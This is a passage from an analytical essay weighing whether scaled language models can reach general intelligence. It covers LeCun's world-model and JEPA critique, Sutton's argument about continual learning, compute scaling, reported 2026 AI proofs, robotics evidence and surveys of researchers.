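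A LessWrong commenter with a doctorate in program synthesis thought the claim meant only that programs are complicated curves, since every program computes a function and fitting functions therefore includes finding programs. Supporters answered that they meant something less obvious. Fitting a polynomial also finds a function, but only from a narrow family the user has chosen, whereas a network can represent almost any efficient program and still tends to find simple ones. The commenter accepted that this made the idea clearer but was surprised that anyone disagreed with it. The commenter also expected networks to resemble the products of evolution, which have many reusable parts but are also fragile and full of odd connections.

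That expectation seems closer to the evidence than a strict comparison with Solomonoff induction, and it also matters for forecasts. Supporters say that if the hypothesis is right, there is no reason in principle to expect a hard limit on what training can learn, though they allow that too little data or inefficient training could still limit it. However, the hidden parity problem shows that gradient descent can't learn some simple programs with any practical amount of compute, so it is important to know whether anything people do resembles that problem.

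### How fast the cost grows

Neither impossibility argument identifies anything in human behavior that would make it unlearnable. The experiments on small networks don't show that human behavior is learnable either, because a network that can discover trigonometry from sums may still be unable to learn how to run a company. But van Rooij and colleagues claim that performance can't scale up, and a consequence of that claim can be compared with measurements.

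METR's time horizon for software tasks grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year after 2019, while effective compute grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year. On these figures, doubling the length of a task took about four times as much effective compute, which means the compute needed rose with roughly the square of the length. That is demanding but far from intractable. If the compute needed to learn a task had instead risen exponentially with its length, every extra hour would have multiplied it by some fixed factor. Steady percentage growth in compute would then have extended the longest manageable task by only the same number of minutes each year.

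The comparison is rough. The time a task takes a person is not the n in the theorem, and some of the progress came from better tools and from letting models write longer chains of thought. Most importantly, most of the tasks were in software, where a program can often check the answer. To support the skeptics, someone would need to find a kind of ordinary human work, such as negotiating or managing people, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds only the same few minutes to the length of task AI can do.

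## 2022 to 2026: The case that language models are the wrong kind of network

In *World Models* (2026), a talk at ETH Zürich, Yann LeCun pointed out that a ten-year-old can do most chores the first time someone asks, which no robot can do. LeCun, who has built neural networks since the 1980s, blames the industry's choice to build everything on language models, rather than neural networks themselves. He left Meta in late 2025 and raised $1.03 billion for AMI Labs, a company working on an alternative, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026).

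In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said there was "no question" in his mind that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He dislikes the term AGI because he considers human intelligence specialized. He cares about how quickly a system learns new tasks, which is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence.

The strength of his claim has varied. In Zürich he called it "impossible" to reach AGI by scaling up language models. Later in June 2026, according to Observer, he said that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". If the second statement is right, the disagreement is about how long that path would take.

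### Whether errors compound

Since 2023 LeCun has argued that generating text one token at a time is bound to fail on long answers. Small errors multiply, as they do over the moves of the Tower of Hanoi. If each token has an independent probability e of ruining the answer for good, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, this is 0.004% for 1,000 tokens. The Financial Express article *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* repeats the conclusion that errors accumulate exponentially.

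The formula is correct, but a model that takes its own output as input can correct an earlier mistake. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of making a correct answer wrong and a 10% chance of making a wrong answer correct. The probability that the answer is wrong then levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, however long the answer gets.

Experience also counts against the argument. If a software task takes a million tokens, a model can succeed half the time only if it makes fewer than one unrecoverable error per million tokens on average. Language models now succeed half the time on some tasks that take people more than a day. Running the program helps them, because a failure reveals the mistake. LeCun's worry is more realistic where nothing reveals an error, and the leading models' accuracy on StateBench fell to chance over long inputs.

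### What a child sees

LeCun's best-known argument compares a language model's training data with what a child sees. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures from an interview that November. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

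Child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes

Text: 20 to 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

LeCun rounds both to 100 terabytes, but by his figures the child has received 1.3 to 1.9 times as much. His rate of 2 megabytes a second comes from two million nerve fibers each carrying a byte a second. This agrees fairly well with a 2006 estimate by Kristin Koch and colleagues of about 10 million bits a second from each eye. His claim that the text would take 400,000 years to read is about right for someone reading eight hours a day.

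But raw bytes are a poor measure of information. At Chinchilla's predicted loss, each token carries about 2.8 bits that the model couldn't predict, so 30 trillion tokens carry only about 10 terabytes. A child's visual input would compress much more, because a bedroom wall looks almost the same from one second to the next and both eyes see nearly the same scene.

LeCun answers that this redundancy is "a feature, not a bug". He is right that a learner needs some redundancy, since it can't learn anything from random noise. But recording every frame twice would double the bytes and the redundancy without teaching the child anything more.

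In the same talk he said that people upload this much video to YouTube in about 30 minutes. Developers could easily supply it if video were all that models lacked. In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a network based on LeCun's ideas, on more than a million hours of video. That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the network understands far less about the world than a four-year-old does. The difference must come from how children learn, from their ability to act as well as watch, or from what they are born with.

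People born blind are a problem for any argument based on vision. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny found in 2019 that blind and sighted adults largely agreed about animals' sizes, shapes and textures, though not their colors. The blind participants seemed to infer much of this from the kind of animal. LeCun's reply, quoted in part in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, is that blind children learn through touch. Blind people show that losing sight, the channel in LeCun's calculation, does little harm to a person's reasoning. But because they also hear and move, they aren't evidence that someone could learn about the world from text alone.

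### What text leaves out

LeCun's broader claim is that intelligence needs some grounding in a reality outside language. In a 2024 interview reposted on the technology site HackerNoon, he accepts that this reality could be simulated but says any environment is much richer than words can express.

In a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that an object on a table obviously moves with the table when someone pushes it. He didn't think any text explained this, and said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, ChatGPT answered such questions correctly. People rarely write the rule down, but a model can infer it from the many things they write about trays, trucks and tablecloths.

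The Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網 gives a newer example. Asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 meters away, many language models recommended walking because it was close, overlooking that the car has to get there too. This is a real failure, but the table example is a reason to be careful about treating it as permanent.

Leading models also no longer learn only from text. *From language models to world models*, by the French data protection authority CNIL, notes that by 2024 some models could interpret images, audio and video. They grasped some of the physical world but sometimes reasoned about it inconsistently. LeCun objects that these models cut images into small pieces and treat them like words, which he told Manyika "doesn't work that well". This objection is to the training method, so the child's 115 terabytes are irrelevant to it.

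### Planning with a world model

LeCun set out his alternative in a 2022 position paper. In the abstract, which Benzon posted on LessWrong in *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun asks how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, and how they could learn to plan. His answer to both questions centers on a world model. In a lecture quoted by Brown University (2026), he defined this as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action.

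A machine with such a model can plan by searching for actions whose predicted result is good. Suppose a cart is at rest at position 0 and should be at rest at position 2 after three steps. Each action changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, and the cart then moves by its new speed. The planner uses the world model to predict the result of each of the 27 possible sequences. Only +1, 0, −1 works. The cart moves to position 1, coasts to position 2 and stops. If it kept accelerating toward the target, it would overshoot, reaching position 3 after two steps.

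Engineers have used this method, called model predictive control, since the 1960s. They usually write the equations of motion themselves, which is impractical for a hospital patient, a chemical plant or a robot in a cluttered room. LeCun wants a network to learn these models from observation.

He contrasts this with a language model that reasons by writing more tokens, and he calls generating many answers and choosing the best "a very primitive form" of search. However, Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows that a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can carry out any search that is practical on an ordinary computer, including a search of the cart's 27 options. LeCun may be right that searching in an abstract space would be more efficient, but someone has to show it by experiment.

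Long plans are harder. LeCun's example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris, which nobody could plan as a sequence of muscle movements. A person first plans to get to the airport and catch a plane, then works out how to reach the airport, and so on down to standing up from the chair. He calls this hierarchical planning "completely open" and says nobody has shown they know how to do it. Language models already do something similar in words when they divide a day's programming into smaller jobs and carry them out, but they don't plan down to the level of muscle movements, which is where a robot needs help.

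### Joint-embedding prediction

A network could learn a world model by predicting the next frames of a video, and LeCun spent years trying this. It is difficult because the future is uncertain. If someone pushes a tall bottle, it will probably fall, but it might fall either way. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the left pixel is 1 if the bottle falls left and the right pixel is 1 if it falls right. If both are equally likely, predicting (1, 0) gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 2 half the time, for an average of 1. Predicting (0.5, 0.5) always gives an error of 0.5. Training therefore favors a blurred image of the bottle falling both ways, which never happens.

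LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids this by predicting a summary of the future. An encoder network E turns the present x and the future y into lists of numbers, and a second network P predicts one list from the other and the action a. Training reduces

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted and actual summaries. The encoder can learn to record that the bottle fell and leave out the direction, so the prediction can be right.

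The network can also bring the error to zero by giving every image the same summary, a failure called collapse that makes the network useless. I-JEPA and V-JEPA prevent this by computing E(y) with a slowly updated copy of the encoder that doesn't receive corrections directly. Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* describes a newer remedy, SIGReg, which keeps the summaries of different images from all being the same by pushing them to spread out in a bell-shaped cloud. Ideally, training would directly maximize the information in the summaries. LeCun says nobody has the right kind of measure for this, so researchers use the best substitute and "cross our fingers".

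The published results are good but limited:

- I-JEPA (2023) learned from unlabeled photographs. A simple classifier using its summaries got 79.3% right on ImageNet, against 77.2% for a network of the same size that had learned by reconstructing pixels and had made over five times as many passes through the data.
- V-JEPA (2024) learned from video. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues showed it pairs of clips, one of which was physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Its prediction error identified the impossible clip 98% of the time on one benchmark, while the multimodal language models they tested were close to chance. On a harder benchmark released that June, V-JEPA 2 was close to chance too, and people were nearly perfect.
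- V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned to control a robot arm from 62 hours of robot recordings. In laboratories it hadn't seen before, it picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere in 80% of attempts and did the same with a box in 65%.
- LeWorldModel (2026) has only 15 million weights. According to 鉅亨網, it succeeded in 96% of attempts at a simulated task of pushing a block into position, and planned up to nearly 50 times faster than existing methods.

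New preprints prove that JEPA recovers the hidden causes of the data if those causes already follow a bell-shaped distribution. LeCun said this was "not a general proof that it works in every case". The headline of Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) makes the broader claim that the preprints "prove the JEPA target".

V-JEPA 2 is also a transformer, and it learns by backpropagation. So LeCun's alternative uses the same kind of network as today's language models, but changes what the network predicts and how a system uses the predictions. He also wants to keep language models. In the design 鉅亨網 describes, a language model handles language, code and mathematics, and a world model handles physical consequences.

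### What LeCun expects in 2027

LeCun made his most specific prediction in a podcast interview in May 2026. According to the summary in Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), he expects the industry to recognize the paradigm shift by early 2027. 鉅亨網 reports his caveat that this doesn't mean anyone will have a solution by then.

LeCun's prediction will be hard to score because he didn't say whose recognition would count. In December 2026 the leading companies are still building on language models, and recent progress has given them little reason to stop. AMI Labs' timetable is a better test. According to Video Highlight's summary of the same interview, LeCun expected demonstrations in robotics, industrial control and health care within 12 to 18 months, which means between May and November 2027.

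### Weights that stay fixed

Richard Sutton objects that language models stop learning when they go into use. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they learn to imitate what people say, whereas an animal learns from what happens after it acts. His view surprised many supporters of scaling, who cite his *Bitter Lesson*. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* presents the reasoning he shares with his colleague Khurram Javed. They argue that because the world is far more complicated than any agent, an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating.

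Continued training is difficult because new learning can overwrite old learning, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a unit computes w1·x1 + w2·x2, and both weights are 1, so it correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). If it is then trained to output 3 for the input (1, 0), gradient descent changes only w1, because the second input is zero. w1 rises to 3, and the unit now outputs 4 for (1, 1). Training on both examples together would instead find weights of 3 and −1, which give the right output for each.

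Large models also lose old abilities when they learn new things. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a language model new facts and then tested it on questions it could answer before. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training, but by 11% when they changed only the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used a model that was shown worked examples to train a copy that wasn't. The copy learned several skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones.

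Networks trained on a long series of tasks can also lose much of their ability to learn new ones. Sutton and colleagues reported in 2024 that one such network classified 89% of images correctly on an early task but 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a network without hidden layers. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a few of the least useful units to random weights. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable" with related ideas, but nobody has shown this in a leading language model used by the public.

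Developers work around the problem by letting models keep notes in files and read them later, and companies replace their models every few months. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* lists the lack of lasting memory among LeCun's objections. Notes partly answer this objection, but a new employee who could remember previous days only by reading a diary would know every client's name and might still not get better at judging a client's mood. Someone could test how much this matters by giving a model and a person the same unfamiliar job for three months and comparing how much each improves.

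### Learning from less

A large model is trained on 20 trillion words, about 200,000 times as many as a child might hear. Part of the gap exists because evolution gives children a head start, and part because the model also learns subjects that children don't, such as tax law and organic chemistry, in dozens of languages.

Researchers have begun to measure how much training can improve when data is fixed but computing is plentiful. In September 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford combined several networks and penalized large weights much more heavily than usual. With 200 million tokens, they got results that would take standard training about five times as much data. In March 2026 Q Labs, a small company, reported a tenfold improvement in data efficiency with 100 million tokens. These are large gains for so little work, but they close only a small part of the gap and may not hold for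 trillions of tokens.

LeCun's two comparisons with children are in some tension. He says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving car companies have millions of hours of data. But he also calculates that a four-year-old has already received more data than the largest language model. Both can be true if years of watching the world make driving easy to learn. Similarly, a language model learns quickly from a few examples in a prompt after an enormous amount of initial training. The disagreement is then about which initial training prepares a learner for driving, and LeCun has a good case that text isn't enough.

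### Proofs and robots

AI's mathematical results of 2026 are the hardest evidence for critics of language models to explain. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that the computer-checked proof shows the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

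On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For a 2-by-2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both have a huge number of terms for larger tables, but the determinant can be computed with a shortcut. The proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

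These results test whether a system can find a long chain of correct reasoning that nobody had found before. They are very strong evidence against the claim that errors must ruin long outputs. Like the Erdős counterexample, they also count against LeCun's complaint to Manyika that a model gives nonsense when a question is too far from those in its training.

LeCun now accepts that language models are good at mathematics. According to Video Highlight's summary, he calls it a field in which language is itself the medium of reasoning, but thinks models lack the creativity for its conceptual side. In Zürich he listed theorem proving with chess and symbolic integration as things that are hard for people but fairly easy for computers. That comparison understates the achievement, because a known procedure can solve most textbook integrals, whereas generations of mathematicians had failed to prove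 the Riemann hypothesis.

The AI systems' creative contribution is less certain for Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, the agents may have started from a human idea. Mathematics also has proof checkers, which negotiation and management lack, and proving a result about fluids doesn't require physical skill in handling them.

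Unlike mathematics, robotics tests how well a model handles noisy sensors, physical consequences and tasks with little training data. At a 2026 conference LeCun said that language models were "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as industrial video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He is especially critical of vision-language-action models, which extend a language model to read camera images and output a robot's movements. 鉅亨網 cites a 2025 test of seven such models, where changes in lighting or camera angle sharply reduced their success.

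Language and images from the internet can still teach a robot something useful, however. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a model trained partly on such data, π0.5, cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. It was slow and made mistakes, but it couldn't have done this from a few hundred hours of its own recordings alone.

By September 2025, Waymo's taxis had covered 127 million miles without a driver, with about 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This success for neural networks owes little to language models, and it took much more than 20 hours of practice. LeCun is right that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, and that companies engineer their taxis heavily and fit them with many sensors.

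The poor performance of robots is therefore weaker evidence against language models than it seems. Developers have trillions of words of text but far less data on robot movements, and robot hands are expensive and break. To isolate the effect of the training method, someone would have to train a JEPA and a vision-language-action model on the same recordings with the same amount of computing, then test both in unfamiliar homes.

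### What researchers believe

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel report with a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Of those asked, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. More than 60% also thought that human-level reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, which is close to Marcus's view.

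The question is ambiguous, because someone who takes scaling to mean making the same network larger could answer "unlikely" and still expect language models to reach general AI with reinforcement learning, tools and better memory. The respondents also answered before AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, and more than a year before the proofs of 2026, so their answers are a poor guide to current opinion.

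People who doubt scaling can also expect human-level AI fairly soon. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the date had been 2060. Many respondents presumably expected new methods to arrive in time, as LeCun does.

The positions in the table below are easier to separate in theory than in a working system. If a language model had a world model trained on video, called a proof checker and updated its own weights, supporters of the last three positions could all claim it as an example of their approach.

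| Position | Who holds it | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neural network will do | Landgrebe and Smith; van Rooij and colleagues, for any feasible machine learning | Very low first scores on unfamiliar games | Proofs of famous open problems; children learn to behave like people |
| Networks need symbols | Marcus | Leading systems use code interpreters and proof checkers | Gold-medal Olympiad proofs in ordinary language, without a checker |
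| Networks, but not language models | LeCun; Sutton | Robots still can't do a child's chores; models in use barely learn from experience | Day-long software tasks and the proofs of 2026; no rival design has comparable results |
| The present line suffices | Branwen, in the scaling hypothesis | Rapid progress in software and mathematics as training grows | Unreliable state tracking, forgetting and a need for far more text than people |
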